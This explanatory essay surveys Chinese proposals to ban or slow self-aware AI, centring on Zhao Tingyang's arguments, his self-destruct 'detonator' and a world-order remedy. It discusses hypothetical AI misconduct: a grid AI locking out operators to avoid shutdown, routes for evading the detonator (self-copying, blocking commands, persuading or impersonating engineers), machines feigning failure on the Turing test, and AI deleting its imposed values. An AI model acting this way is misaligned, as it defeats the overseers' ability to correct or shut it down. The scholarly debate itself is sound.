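# Chinese proposals to keep AI below self-aware general intelligence

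## What do these proposals ask for, and who makes them?

Since the mid-2010s, a small number of Chinese scholars have argued that artificial intelligence should not acquire a mind of its own, or at least not soon. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a worldwide ban on AI that can reflect on itself. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that people must stop some technologies at the source. Zeng Yi, who works on AI and its ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asks developers to slow down. A ban like Zhao's is a cap, a permanent limit on what sort of AI anyone may build, while a slowdown is a delay that lasts for a fixed time or until developers meet stated safety conditions. Much of the disagreement is about whether a machine could become aware of itself, and Chinese authors use the words for self-awareness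 in several ways.

### The vocabulary

In this debate, self-consciousness, or self-awareness (自我意识), means a system's ability to think about itself and its own rules and to act on the result. The system need not feel anything. A person uses this ability when she notices that a rule of thumb keeps failing and replaces it, but a program that only gets faster at following its programmers' rules does not. Zhao wants to ban machines that have this ability ("reflective AI" for short), and he thinks a machine without it stays under human control however powerful it becomes.

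Zeng uses "self-awareness" in a sense closer to the everyday one. Shen (2023) reports in *对话曾毅* that Zeng thinks today's language models have no concept of "I". He argues that a system without a self cannot tell itself from others, so it cannot put itself in another's place, feel empathy or really understand emotion. Zeng therefore sees self-awareness as a precondition of moral feeling, while Zhao sees it as a power over one's own rules. A machine might conceivably be self-aware in Zhao's sense but not in Zeng's.

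The sociologist Yu Hai distinguished intelligence from consciousness in the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2017), when an engineer asked him about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's forecast that inorganic beings will replace organic ones. Yu agreed with Harari that every smart machine so far has only intelligence and no consciousness. But he said the forecast then fails, because it assumes that the inorganic beings are conscious.

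General AI (通用人工智能, often AGI) is AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work at about human level. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng defined it as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, a definition that does not include a self, and said it had broad prospects for use. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, but Zeng also described it as a life-like entity that would develop "autonomous consciousness". Zhao likewise defines "super-AI" as self-aware. Because both men mean more than very high ability, an argument against superintelligence in their sense does not automatically apply to a system that outperforms humans at everything but has no awareness.

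The most troublesome term is strong AI (强人工智能), which can mean general AI or AI with a mind. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, a paper on technical safeguards, use it to mean general AI, as their English title shows. But they also list uncontrollable autonomous consciousness as one of three sources of risk, along with uninterpretable models and unreliable algorithms and hardware, so their argument still involves AI with a mind. Their use of "consciousness" varies too. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the newsletter Logogram, the word seems in one place to mean whatever lets humans learn from few examples, and in another a quality that helps a machine evade human control.

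The philosopher Wei Yidong separates the two questions more clearly. Wei (2025), in *人工智能发展如何抉择*, reports the common division into weak AI, which is specialised, and strong AI, which is embodied or general. He then proposes a second division by mind, from "mindless" machines, through those that imitate mind, to "minded" ones. Jiang treats strong AI as a stage between weak and super AI. In an interview with the journalist Liu (2015), in *智能机器人会超越人类吗*, he said the step from weak to strong might take decades. Forecasts for the step from strong to super ranged from two to thirty years. Jiang thought that any loss of control would begin at the strong stage and be complete at the super stage. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University, disputes that this progress is continuous. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, argues that it has breaks, including one where a tool becomes an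 agent.

Generality and self-awareness need separate names because a system could be general without being self-aware, or move towards self-awareness without being general. A system might draft contracts, repair software and plan laboratory experiments as well as a competent professional, yet be unable to examine the rules by which it does so. Zhao's ban would not cover it. Jiang told Liu that he had been losing most of his games to a board-game program that learned from expert games on the internet. He then found a Ming dynasty opening that was in no online database, and his share of wins rose from under 20 per cent to 70. A programmer could have fixed this weakness with a rule such as "after repeated losses, learn from the opponent". Jiang would be frightened by a program that wrote this rule for itself, beyond anything its designers had set. Such a program might still only play a board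 game, but it would have taken a first step towards self-awareness in the sense used here, because it would have found a fault in its own rules and changed them. Jiang knew of no proven case of a program doing this.

Some philosophers go further and hold that self-aware AI is more feasible than general AI. In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, Wang and Ma argue that general AI of the ChatGPT kind is impossible in principle, but that AI with features of consciousness is possible in theory. They base the second claim on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so that something other than a brain could have it. Few people who have used recent models will easily accept the first claim. Still, their argument shows that a cap on general AI and a cap on self-aware AI would limit different things.

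### Four demands

The first demand is to prohibit AI that is aware of itself. Zhao makes this demand most directly, calling for a ban on reflective AI. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University who builds computer models of the brain, took a similar position at a round table in Shanghai in July 2017, recorded in Wen Hui Bao's *人工智能* (2017). He said that his field was moving from simulating calculation to simulating reasoning and memory, and that it might have to brake once it reached human consciousness. He suggested legislation modelled on the laws on cloning. His position differs slightly from Zhao's because "human consciousness" includes feeling and dreaming (one of his examples was the robot that dreams in the film *I, Robot*), whereas Zhao is concerned with a machine's control over its own rules.

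Another demand is to keep AI a tool. Liang Zheng, of Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, told Shen in 2023 that keeping AI a tool for good requires regulators to follow its development closely and respond quickly. He compared AI to the car, which had brakes before it went on mass sale and got airbags a century after its invention. Liang is an optimist, and his version of the demand is mild. A stricter version would also confine each system to a specialised job. It would forbid much that Zhao permits, including the system described above that drafts contracts and repairs software but is aware of nothing.

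Jiang asks for restraint earlier, in the research itself, though he does not expect China to stop alone. At the 2017 round table he compared AI to a tiger cub whose keepers reassure one another that it is still too small to eat anyone. He thought it more sensible to settle the dangers before deciding whether to raise the animal. But when the neuroscientist Lin Longnian objected that American and British laboratories would carry on regardless, Jiang conceded the point. He placed AI among the contested technologies that China "now has to" pursue, and said that if the country developed military AI, it should do so in the same spirit as it built its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

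The request to slow down comes from Zeng. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a pause of at least six months on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told Shen that six months would be better than nothing but probably too short to think through the risks and guard against them. In the China Daily interview of February 2026 he still wanted more time, saying it is better "to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety". Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the 2023 letter. According to Logogram, he later said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear, which is hard to reconcile with a pause.

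| Demand | Proponent | Profession | Date | What would remain allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit self-aware AI | Zhao Tingyang | Philosopher | 2020 (English 2021) | Any AI, however capable, that cannot reflect on its own rules |
| Prohibit self-aware AI | Wei Hui | Computer scientist | 2017 | Simulation of calculation, reasoning and memory, up to human consciousness |
| Keep AI a tool | Liang Zheng | Scholar of AI governance | 2023 | Everyday uses with AI content labelled; high-risk uses under strict control |
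| Stop or restrict the research | Jiang Xiaoyuan | Historian of science | 2017 | Work that foreign competition forces on China, including military AI |
| Slow it down | Zeng Yi | AI researcher | 2023, 2026 | All of it, at a pace that safety work can match |

These demands do not form a single programme, and some conflict. Zeng told China Daily that a superintelligence may become self-aware and that rules imposed from outside will probably not control it, so ideally it would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own accord. Zhao would forbid such a machine. Other demands concern AI that is not self-aware. Jiang, for example, advised local governments not to encourage factory robots whose only merit is cutting costs, since mass unemployment could unsettle society. A cap at self-awareness would address only the second of two worries that Qin distinguishes in *人工智能的心智及其限度*. The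 first is that AI without any self-awareness is making the world severely unequal, which Qin bases on experience and empirical study. The second is that self-aware AI might dominate or end humanity, which Qin traces mainly to science fiction and normative argument.

### The setting

The Chinese discussion began before the events that made it popular. Jiang's interview with Liu dates from April 2015. Its foreign reference points were the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers will overtake human intelligence in 2045, Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Hollywood films. Jiang was already calling AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humans were doing.

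In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game with a very long history in China. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie by three games to none. Yu Hai, who chaired the round table that July, compared the defeat to the blows that Copernicus, Marx and Freud had dealt to human pride. Wei Hui saw little scientific value in AlphaGo but a great deal of commercial value. He said Chinese companies had grasped its importance only after it succeeded, when they hurried to set up AI departments. Also in July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for developing AI, so anyone who later proposed a limit did so in a country that had just decided to push ahead with the technology.

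In late 2017 the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research institute with a base at Peking University, began bringing together AI scientists and philosophers. Over 18 months of dialogues and workshops, it asked them how technology is changing the nature of humans and machines, what ethical framework should govern relations between the two, which human values (if any) AI should learn, and where Chinese philosophy should go next. These discussions led to a Chinese-language book of more than 300 pages in 2020. The press release for the institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* lists 17 contributors, trained in Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism, Western philosophy or the sciences. An English volume with contributions from nine philosophers followed in 2021.

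The project published the proposals but did not adopt them. Zhao's essay, whose title calls the endless advance of technology a dangerous gamble, appeared in a Chinese volume alongside one by Zeng on building a harmonious society of humans and AI, and another on AI and the Daoist religion.

### A minority, mostly in Chinese

Those who ask for a limit are a minority among Chinese writers on AI and do not form a movement. Song (2021), the editor of *Intelligence and Wisdom*, notes that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence, and that the existential risks of AI have caused much less panic in China than in the West. When Wei Hui called for a bottom line at the 2017 round table, Lin predicted that conscious robots would become a major direction of research and that every country would pour resources into it. Yang Qingfeng told Xinmin Weekly (2025)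 that people should regard humanoid robots as a "potential other" and not purely as tools. He would fix some basic values firmly but not restrict the robots' capacity to evolve.

Many proposals between these camps urge caution but stop short of a cap. Wang and Zhang, in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, agree that not everything possible in AI ought to be done, and ask for forward-looking assessment, adaptive governance and periodic review. Wang Yanyu, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science, is more pessimistic. In *人工智能风险研究*, Wang (2020) doubts that present forms of governance can contain the risks of strong AI, partly because companies fail to police themselves and no area of innovation is treated as off limits. Even so, he proposes founding a specialised field of research on AI risk, which suggests that few people were working on the subject in 2020.

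Only part of this writing is available in English. Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, circulated an early English translation of an essay by Zhao. He says in *The Bostrom of China?* that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, and that a professor of political philosophy then told him Zhao is very influential in China. Zhao's short book on AI came out in Chinese in 2022, and Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, gives English readers some idea of it. Nine of the 17 essays in the Chinese Berggruen volume have no counterpart in the English volume's table of contents. These include Zeng's essay and one by the philosopher He Huaihong, who proposed thinking about AI as if from the Axial Age, the period in the first millennium BC that produced Confucius, the Buddha and the Greek philosophers.

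## Why does Zhao Tingyang want AI that can reflect on itself prohibited?

Zhao wants a ban because he thinks a machine becomes a mortal threat to humans once it is aware of itself, and that engineers could never build a wholly reliable safeguard into such a machine. He developed these claims between 2018 and 2022 and brought them together in an essay published in English in 2021.

### Self-awareness and power

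Zhao does not object to machines just because they are powerful. He points out that every machine outdoes people at its own job, which is why people build them. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, can beat any human at Go but is not a threat to anyone. He takes the same view of self-driving cars and AI doctors, and thinks that even an all-purpose robot would only be a new source of labour.

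Zhao argues that humans are the most dangerous creatures on earth because free will and self-awareness make them capable of any evil deed. Only something with the same two qualities and more power could be more dangerous. He compares the makers of such an AI to the God of the creation story, who gave humans free will and could then no longer control what they thought or did. This did not endanger God, who remained infinitely stronger than his creatures, but humans would be giving free will to something stronger than themselves.

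Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argued that AI would become a challenge to mankind once it could reflect on its own system, because it would then know how to remake that system with new rules. It could therefore remove any limit its designers had written into it.

Zhao's argument depends heavily on his claim that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, and that claim is doubtful. Suppose a program runs a power grid and its only goal is to keep the voltage steady. If it predicts that its operators will shut it down and that the voltage would then drift, it may lock them out. It could do this without questioning its goal or changing any of its rules. A reflective machine might be even harder to control, but the grid program is dangerous because it can plan and because it controls the grid, and Zhao's ban would not restrict either.

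Zhao also expects a good deal of harm from AI that is not self-aware. The 2018 essay that Ding circulated in English lists four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars (which Zhao separates from the familiar trolley problem), unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. In 2021 he wrote that unemployment would pass, since earlier technological revolutions had created new jobs in services and knowledge work. He worried more that people who neither work nor need each other would find life empty. He also feared that a privileged class would use AI and gene editing to live longer and become more intelligent, then shut everyone else out. He thought the resulting wars might destroy humanity before any super-AI could. If he is right, the ban might not address the danger that arrives first.

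### Why better machines would not simply wake up

Zhao thinks a computer is unlikely to become self-aware merely by getting faster or more accurate. He distinguishes a "technological upgrade", which makes a thing better at what it already does, from an "existential upgrade", which turns it into a higher kind of thing. He notes that many viruses, fish, reptiles and mammals have evolved almost to perfection in their functions without becoming a higher kind of being. He therefore thinks scientists would have to build the existential upgrade into a computer.

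Animals are an awkward example for Zhao because humans descend from other mammals, and on the ordinary evolutionary account nobody implanted self-awareness in them. It emerged through a long series of changes, each of which made some ancestor slightly better at surviving. Zhao fairly says that the existential upgrade of a species remains a mystery, but that means we can't be sure machines would become self-aware only if someone deliberately made them so.

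His second reason comes from mathematical logic. A computer works by preset rules, and Zhao argues that no algorithm, however powerful, can change those rules on its own. He compares a computer to a mathematical system, which keeps producing theorems but does not by itself produce a statement about the system as a whole. He says such a statement appeared only when the logician Kurt Gödel forced mathematics to refer to itself.

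What Gödel proved in 1931, in its usual modern form, is that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, contains sentences that the system can neither prove nor disprove. He gave every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He could then construct a sentence G that is equivalent, within the system, to the statement that G has no proof there:

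G ↔ ¬Provable(⌜G⌝)

(The corner brackets stand for the number of the formula inside them.) If the system proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, and so contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. Since G amounts to the claim that G has no proof, G is true.

This does not support Zhao's argument. G was already a sentence of arithmetic, and Gödel showed how to find it without adding anything to the system. Much of the reflection can also take place inside the system, since ordinary arithmetic can prove that G is unprovable in arithmetic if arithmetic is consistent. Fixed rules also do not stop a computer from working on its own program. A program is stored as data, and programmers have long written software that reads its own code and rewrites parts of it.

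Software of this sort can revise a great deal of itself, even though it does so according to some deeper rule that it cannot alter and, at the lowest level, the processor's instructions never change. Zhao could reply that this fixed rule prevents the software from reflecting on itself. But a person's neurons follow laws of physics that she cannot alter either, and Zhao does not conclude that people are unable to reflect.

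He also offers tests he calls "odd problems". Zhao says a computer can work out the ten-thousandth digit of pi, but if asked for the last digit it will calculate for ever. It would also get stuck in a loop over "this sentence is a lie". He adds Plato's puzzle that to find an answer we must be able to recognise it, but if we can recognise it, we must already know it. He admits that people cannot solve strict paradoxes either, but they can put a hopeless question aside, and when the rules fail they can revise them or invent new ones. He sees a computer's mind as closed, which is also why it is so efficient. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go well because Go is a closed world.

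A programmer can stop a computer from calculating pi forever by setting a time limit or supplying the proof that the digits never end. Zhao allows for this by excluding cases where people have supplied the right answers beforehand. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means we can learn little from these odd problems about any system that has learned from a large library of human writing, which discusses all of them at length.

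### Language as the way in

Zhao suggests that Alan Turing may have chosen conversation as his test of machine intelligence because he saw that command of language amounts to a capacity for self-awareness. People can use a natural language to describe that same language, as they do when they write dictionaries of all its words and grammars of all its rules. Zhao would therefore count a machine as a thinking species if it could answer questions with the same level of thought as a human.

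In the 2019 paper, Zhao gave particular weight to the possibility that AI would invent an all-purpose language of its own, as rich as a human one, and could then do anything it wanted. Zhou reports that the 2022 book explains why: a machine could use such a language to reinterpret, rebuild and redefine every program system. For example, an ordinary control program just carries out the rule "never open this valve without a human's approval", but a machine with such a language could also treat the rule as a sentence that it can quote, ask the reason for, and replace with another.

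This is hard to reconcile with the claim that scientists would have to implant self-awareness. If a language as rich as ours brings the power of reflection with it, a company that trains a machine to talk as well as a person may make it self-aware without meaning to. Zhao wrote this before ChatGPT, but the problem for a ban exists whether today's chatbots think at a human level or only talk as if they did. A law can forbid a deliberate step to create self-awareness, but if self-awareness can be a by-product of something useful, the law would have to restrict the useful thing. Zhao's assurance that AI may safely grow to any level of power would then no longer hold.

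Qin raises a related complaint that Zhao has defined self-consciousness only in humans, and has not shown how a machine would come to have it or offered a way to test for it. This is largely right. Zhao describes what a reflective machine could do and what would make it so dangerous, and leaves the technical question to scientists.

### Why not give it good values?

Zhao argues that teaching very powerful AI to care about humans would fail, though many people who expect such AI hope to do it. He discusses the idea as a thought experiment, which he says was perhaps first proposed by the novelist Isaac Asimov, and gives three reasons against it.

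- People hold different and conflicting values, so somebody would have to choose among them. Whichever set the AI learned, it would oppose or even despise the people who held another.
- An AI with emotions and values would probably sharpen human quarrels and wars. People already use their values to justify making enemies, and a powerful machine would join in.
- A self-aware AI would put its own needs first. A moral code that served only humans would limit its freedom, so it would probably delete the code as if it were a virus.

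The first two reasons assume that the machine adopts the values, and the last assumes that it does not. The reasons are consistent, because Zhao can say that the project fails either way. But in the last reason, the machine deletes the code to maximise its own freedom, and Zhao does not explain why it would want to do that. A machine could presumably examine all its rules without wanting to change any of them.

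Zhao writes that if a super-AI does appear, we can only hope that it has no emotions or values at all, because a mind without preferences is unlikely to think of doing evil. He likens such a mind to the Buddha nature and to the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi's phrase "I have lost myself", where the lost self is the one with desires and prejudices. He made a similar point in 2019, when he wrote that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values. It seems to follow that self-awareness is dangerous mainly when combined with desire. A ban on giving machines desires would then avert much of the harm that a ban on reflection is meant to prevent. Zhao does call human-like minds the most dubious area of AI research, but the ban he wants is on reflection.

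Zhao ends this part of the argument with the Monkey King from the classic novel *Journey to the West*, an immortal whom the gods could not stop from rampaging through heaven. They still thought him dangerous after he was shut up under a mountain, and he stopped being a threat only when he attained Buddhahood. Zhao concludes that it would be reckless to make a Monkey King of our own. But in the story, heaven finally became safe because the monkey's own mind changed, which is closer to Zeng Yi's hope for a machine that becomes moral of its own accord than to a prohibition.

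### Shengsheng

Zhao bases his general rule for technology on shengsheng (生生), an idea from the Book of Changes, the ancient Chinese classic of divination and philosophy. It means, roughly, that life should go on producing life. From this he develops a kind of rationality that people use to work out what keeps life going, which he distinguishes from the kind they use to seek truth and work out what is technically feasible. He says people need both, but survival sets the limit. In his view, nobody may do anything that threatens the continued existence of the species, so nobody should develop a technology capable of destroying the species or civilisation.

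Zhao supports the rule with a history of the word zuo (作), "to make". The oldest form of the character is usually thought to show the making of a shirt collar. Zhao prefers to see a foot pressing a plough into the earth, since farming makes things grow and so makes a future. The Book of Changes lists the inventions of early civilisation, including nets, farm tools, markets, boats and writing, and he reads them all as inventions for survival. Technology had extended human power over the future, but he argues that since 1945, when weapons of mass destruction arrived, it has also been able to end that future. He sees modern finance as another gamble of the same kind, because it trades on a future that nobody can guarantee and depends on technology to keep growth going.

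The etymology rests on a disputed oracle-bone character and cannot settle what laboratories should do now, but Zhao's rule does not depend on it. Most people would agree that no benefit is worth a serious risk of extinction. The problem is the word "capable", because Zhao gives no odds and many technologies could destroy civilisation in some imaginable sequence of events. Some of these might also prevent a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic, in which case a rule that puts survival first would support both developing and prohibiting them. Zhao's answer, as far as he has one, is that nobody can predict which risks humanity would be unable to bear, so going ahead with AI and gene editing is a gamble and cannot be a rational choice.

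Zhao also objects to super-AI for a reason other than extinction. Even if the machine were kind and protected humanity, he argues, people would have created their own overlord. They would lose what he calls their existential sovereignty and go on living without much to live for. Shengsheng, as a rule about survival, does not obviously forbid this outcome, so Zhao needs a second value, something like self-government. Anyone who cares less about self-government than he does could accept shengsheng and still welcome the machine.

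### Four conditions and a detonator

In the 2021 essay Zhao lists four "minimum safety conditions" for humans and super-AI to live together.

1. The two must not compete for resources, above all energy. Both would need an almost unlimited supply, from very efficient solar power or stable nuclear fusion.
2. Humans must keep technical control. The AI should contain a program that destroys it if it tries to alter or delete its own programming, or to tamper with the self-destruct program itself.
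3. People must plan for extreme cases, because even this device would not make them completely safe and no program that humans write for a super-AI could be foolproof.
4. Only a prohibition on all-capable AI that can reflect on itself would make safety certain. An AI that humans can control has to have a flawed intelligence.

Zhao calls the device a "Gödelian Program Detonator". Suppose a super-AI runs a country's water, electricity and hospitals, and its program forbids it to cut off a district without an official's consent. During a drought, the AI concludes that this rule is causing deaths and drafts a better one. When it tries to overwrite the old rule, the detonator fires and gives an order that nobody can reverse. Trying to remove the detonator first would also have set it off.

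The AI might get round the detonator in several ways. Zhao says in general terms that a machine that can reflect on itself may also have an unforeseen ability to crack human programming. Other ways are more ordinary. The AI could leave its own program alone and write a copy without the detonator on another computer. It could stop the order from reaching the hardware. It could persuade an engineer to remove the detonator by claiming it was faulty. If the rules allowed the AI to keep notes for its own use, it could also write itself new instructions there and act differently without changing its program.

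It is also hard to define what should trigger the detonator. A system that learns from experience changes itself constantly. If every change counted as tampering, the detonator would destroy the AI soon after it started work, but if the designers exempted learning, the AI could use learning to get around the rule about consent. Human engineers would also need to correct mistakes. If the detonator didn't block their corrections too, the AI would have a reason to impersonate them.

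If the detonator works as intended in the drought example, the water, electricity and hospitals all fail together. Zhao also sees this danger, but in a different scenario. He suggests that a self-aware AI might suffer from something like a mental disorder and stubbornly try to destroy itself after humans had come to rely on it for survival. Losing it would then be a disaster, or would return civilisation to pre-modern conditions. A detonator would make it easy for the AI to destroy itself. It would also be much less effective as a threat, because people who could not live without the AI would want its engineers to disarm the detonator, and the AI could work this out too.

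Zhao hopes that Gödel can help here. He wants the detonator to have a structure like that of a Gödelian sentence, so that even an AI with the power of self-reflection could not resolve it, and he says that Gödel proved there are unresolvable loopholes in every system. The theorem is narrower than that. It applies to consistent systems with enough arithmetic and a listable set of axioms, and some simpler mathematical theories are complete, so that they settle every question they can express. More to the point, the theorem concerns what a system can prove. An AI does not have to prove anything about a file in order to delete it, much as a burglar can cut through a lock without understanding how it works. Even an unprovable sentence puts up little resistance, since a mathematician who wants G can simply add it as a new axiom. (The enlarged system then has an unprovable sentence of its own, but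 nothing has prevented the change.)

If results of this kind apply to the detonator at all, they are just as likely to cause problems for its designers. Logicians have shown that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever take a particular step. Engineers can still verify many individual programs, but they have no general procedure for certifying that a self-rewriting AI will never get past its detonator.

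Zhao calls the device a "philosophical fancy" that would depend on science to become real, and says it illustrates the need to give AI an Achilles heel. As an illustration, it doesn't weaken his case. The failure of the Gödel analogy even supports the conclusion he wants to draw, that no built-in safeguard is enough.

The list as a whole is odder, because abundant energy and a self-destruct program are precautions for living alongside a super-AI, which wouldn't exist if the prohibition held. One can read the list as an argument by elimination: removing the AI's motive to fight and limiting its means may both fail, so nobody should build it. Zhao's wording supports this reading, since he describes the prohibition as the only sure method. But he presents all four items as minimum conditions for coexistence, and a government could adopt the energy and self-destruct measures without the ban.

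Zhao's prohibition is also narrower than his reasoning, because it covers only AI that is both all-capable and able to reflect. Jiang Xiaoyuan's imaginary board-game program, which finds a fault in its own rules and writes better ones, would be reflective but far from all-capable, so Zhao's wording would permit it. Yet he argues throughout that danger comes from self-awareness and that ability makes no difference. To be consistent, he should either forbid the program too or, if he would permit it because it can only play a game, accept that ability matters.

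### Why a ban would need a new world order

Zhao does not expect ethics to hold AI back, because he writes that moral criticism has no effect on capital, technology and power once they act together. A ban in one country would not be enough either. He argues that choices that are rational for each party do not add up to a choice that is rational for all, and he cites the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to develop super-AI, and their leaders rank the results as follows, with 4 as the best.

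| | Country B abstains | Country B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A abstains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Country A develops** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A scores more by developing than by abstaining, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both develop and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had abstained. Zhao thinks that existing methods of public choice, including democracy, cannot get people out of such traps.

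His remedy is the tianxia (天下) system, a world order in which "all under heaven" forms one political unit with a global constitution. He gives it three principles. The first is to make the world internal to itself, so that no country can push its costs on to outsiders, because there are no outsiders. Next comes "relational rationality", which puts reducing the harm that parties do to each other ahead of maximising what each one gets. In the table it would direct both countries to abstain. The last is "Confucian improvement". Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Zhao asks that everyone be better off. If uᵢ is person i's welfare before the change and vᵢ is her welfare afterwards, the two standards are:

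- Pareto improvement: vᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every i, and vᵢ > uᵢ for at least one i
- Confucian improvement: vᵢ > uᵢ for every i

Zhao considers controlling dangerous technology one of the most important uses of such an order. He does not say who would inspect the laboratories or what would happen to a country that cheated, and the order currently has no institutions that could enact his ban.

The dilemma in the table also depends on what the leaders believe. They rank developing alone as the best result, which makes sense only if they expect to control what they build. A leader who agreed with Zhao would expect a super-AI to become everyone's master, including her own country's, so she would rank developing last and abstain whatever the other side did. If governments accepted Zhao's premises, much of the need for a world constitution would disappear. A ban would have to restrain the governments that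 doubt him or think they can manage the risk, and those governments are also the least likely to hand over the power to restrain them.

The prohibition is also in tension with Zhao's fear that a small group will control advanced technology and use it to keep everyone else down. An authority strong enough to stop every laboratory in the world from building reflective AI would have that kind of control. His three principles describe how the authority should behave, but not what would make it behave that way.

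### From 2018 to the ChatGPT era

Zhao has changed the emphasis of his argument more than its substance. According to Ding's summary of the 2018 essay, Zhao already considered superintelligence an existential risk and called for boundless energy, a self-destruct device and a tianxia system. The summary doesn't mention a prohibition, but it is only a partial list, so the essay may have included one. In the 2019 paper, Zhao turned to how a machine might become self-conscious, and introduced reflection, language and the danger of human values. By 2021 he had combined these ideas, discussed gene editing alongside AI, and explicitly called for the prohibition.

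Zhao's 2022 Chinese book covers much of the same ground in ten chapters. According to Zhou, it introduces AI as a problem of "de-existence", meaning that one kind of being may put an end to another. Zhao fears that super-AI could rewrite social norms as well as its own programs. But because the book is a collection of essays, its agreement with the earlier work doesn't show that he reconsidered the question and reached the same answer.

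Zhao has continued to write about AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities* (Zhao 2027), has nine chapters, three of them in a part called "The ChatGPT Era". (The copyright date is 2027, but the retailer Agenda Bookshop listed the book for 17 September 2026.) One of the three is about the self-reflexivity of consciousness, so he is still concerned with the ability he wanted to keep out of machines. The others deal with problems of knowledge that AI returns to humanity, and with a new enlightenment built on "verb-based thinking". The Chinese title referred to a myth or a dirge, while the English one refers to a future with two kinds of subject, human and machine. The change may mean that Zhao has become more willing to live with a machine that has a mind, or only that his publisher wanted a less gloomy title.

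## Why do some historians of science want AI limited or stopped?

Zhao's case for a ban rests on a theory about minds, but the historians of science Jiang Xiaoyuan and Liu Yidong rely more on how people have behaved with earlier technologies. They think researchers rarely stop once they have started, so anyone who wants to prevent a dangerous technology has to act early. Both men worry about machines that turn against people, but much of their argument would hold even if no machine ever became self-aware.

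### Jiang's fear of noticing too late

In 2015 the journalist Liu recorded Jiang's reasons for expecting a loss of control to begin at the strong stage, before superintelligence. Jiang argued mainly that nobody can predict a breakthrough, so it might come soon, and that people might not recognise it when it came. By the time the signs were obvious, it could be too late to act. He imagined rebellious machines agreeing among themselves to fail the Turing test so as not to alarm anyone.

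He also rejected the common view that a creation cannot surpass its maker, pointing out that no theorem proves it and that children are often cleverer than their parents. Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, told Liu that a machine learns only within its program, which people write. This objection is weaker now, because a modern language model learns how to answer questions in training rather than from rules that people write out. The problem with Jiang's idea about the Turing test is that no result could count against it, since a machine that passes is alarming and one that fails may have done so on purpose.

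Jiang takes many of his examples from fiction. He and a colleague, Mu Yunqiu, had just translated science fiction stories from the journal *Nature*, about ten of them on AI and most with absurd endings. He used the film *Lucy*, whose heroine's mental powers grow faster and faster, to illustrate the passage from strong to super AI. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, objects to this sort of reasoning in *阐释的偏差*, arguing that films portray AI according to the rules of art and psychology, get the technology wrong, and leave the public with needless hopes or panic. His objection is fair in the case of *Lucy*, because the film is not evidence of how fast a real system would improve.

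But some of Jiang's points don't depend on the plots. Isaac Asimov wrote that a robot's intelligence has a fixed limit because its body can hold only so much computer. Jiang replied that a robot connected to the internet has no such limit, and that an AI with no body could order parts and have people assemble them.

### The round table of July 2017

Jiang debated these questions before an audience of about 300 at the Shanghai round table on 8 July 2017. Yu Hai, who chaired the discussion, sided with Jiang on some points against the two scientists, Wei Hui and Lin Longnian.

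Wen Hui Bao's record of the discussion supports Jiang's view better than any film does. Wei Hui had shown a slide about how hard it is to assign guilt when a driverless car causes an accident, and Jiang asked what he proposed to do about it. Wei Hui answered that researchers still understood such dangers poorly and would therefore keep pushing the technology forward. For example, he said, a car's camera can mistake other red and green objects for traffic lights, so a designer might give every crossing an internet address and let the car look up the state of the lights. In theory this works perfectly, but a hacker who altered the website could cause crashes. Wei Hui said the designer would want to try it anyway because it was new. He added that as long as a risk is small or controllable, researchers think more about whether an idea is challenging and feasible.

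Lin defended research more firmly. He blamed the harm on the people who use science, and said that fear of technology does nothing for a nation's survival. Yu argued that existence is the highest principle for human society, quoting a line about life from the Book of Changes, which Zhao also uses. Lin replied that AI need not end in human extinction. He put the odds at 50 per cent that we would destroy the machines and 50 per cent that they would destroy us. Jiang asked why anyone should then build them. Lin cited foreign competition, and warned that a country which stopped would end up where China was a century ago, backward and at the mercy of others. He also compared AI to animal experiments, which harm the animals but help patients with brain diseases. The comparison fails at the odds he had just given, because human extinction would kill the patients too.

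The newspaper's headline urged AI researchers to sprint for original work while applying ethical "brakes", but the speakers differed on what restraints they wanted. Jiang wanted people to settle the dangers before starting. Wei Hui wanted a law that would stop researchers at human consciousness but leave them free until then. Yu wanted politics, negotiation and law to restrain AI, and ultimately recommended embracing it with both scientific exploration and ethical reflection. Lin did not ask for any restraint. Wei Hui, a computer scientist, came closest to Zhao's prohibition, so the debate did not simply divide the humanities from the sciences.

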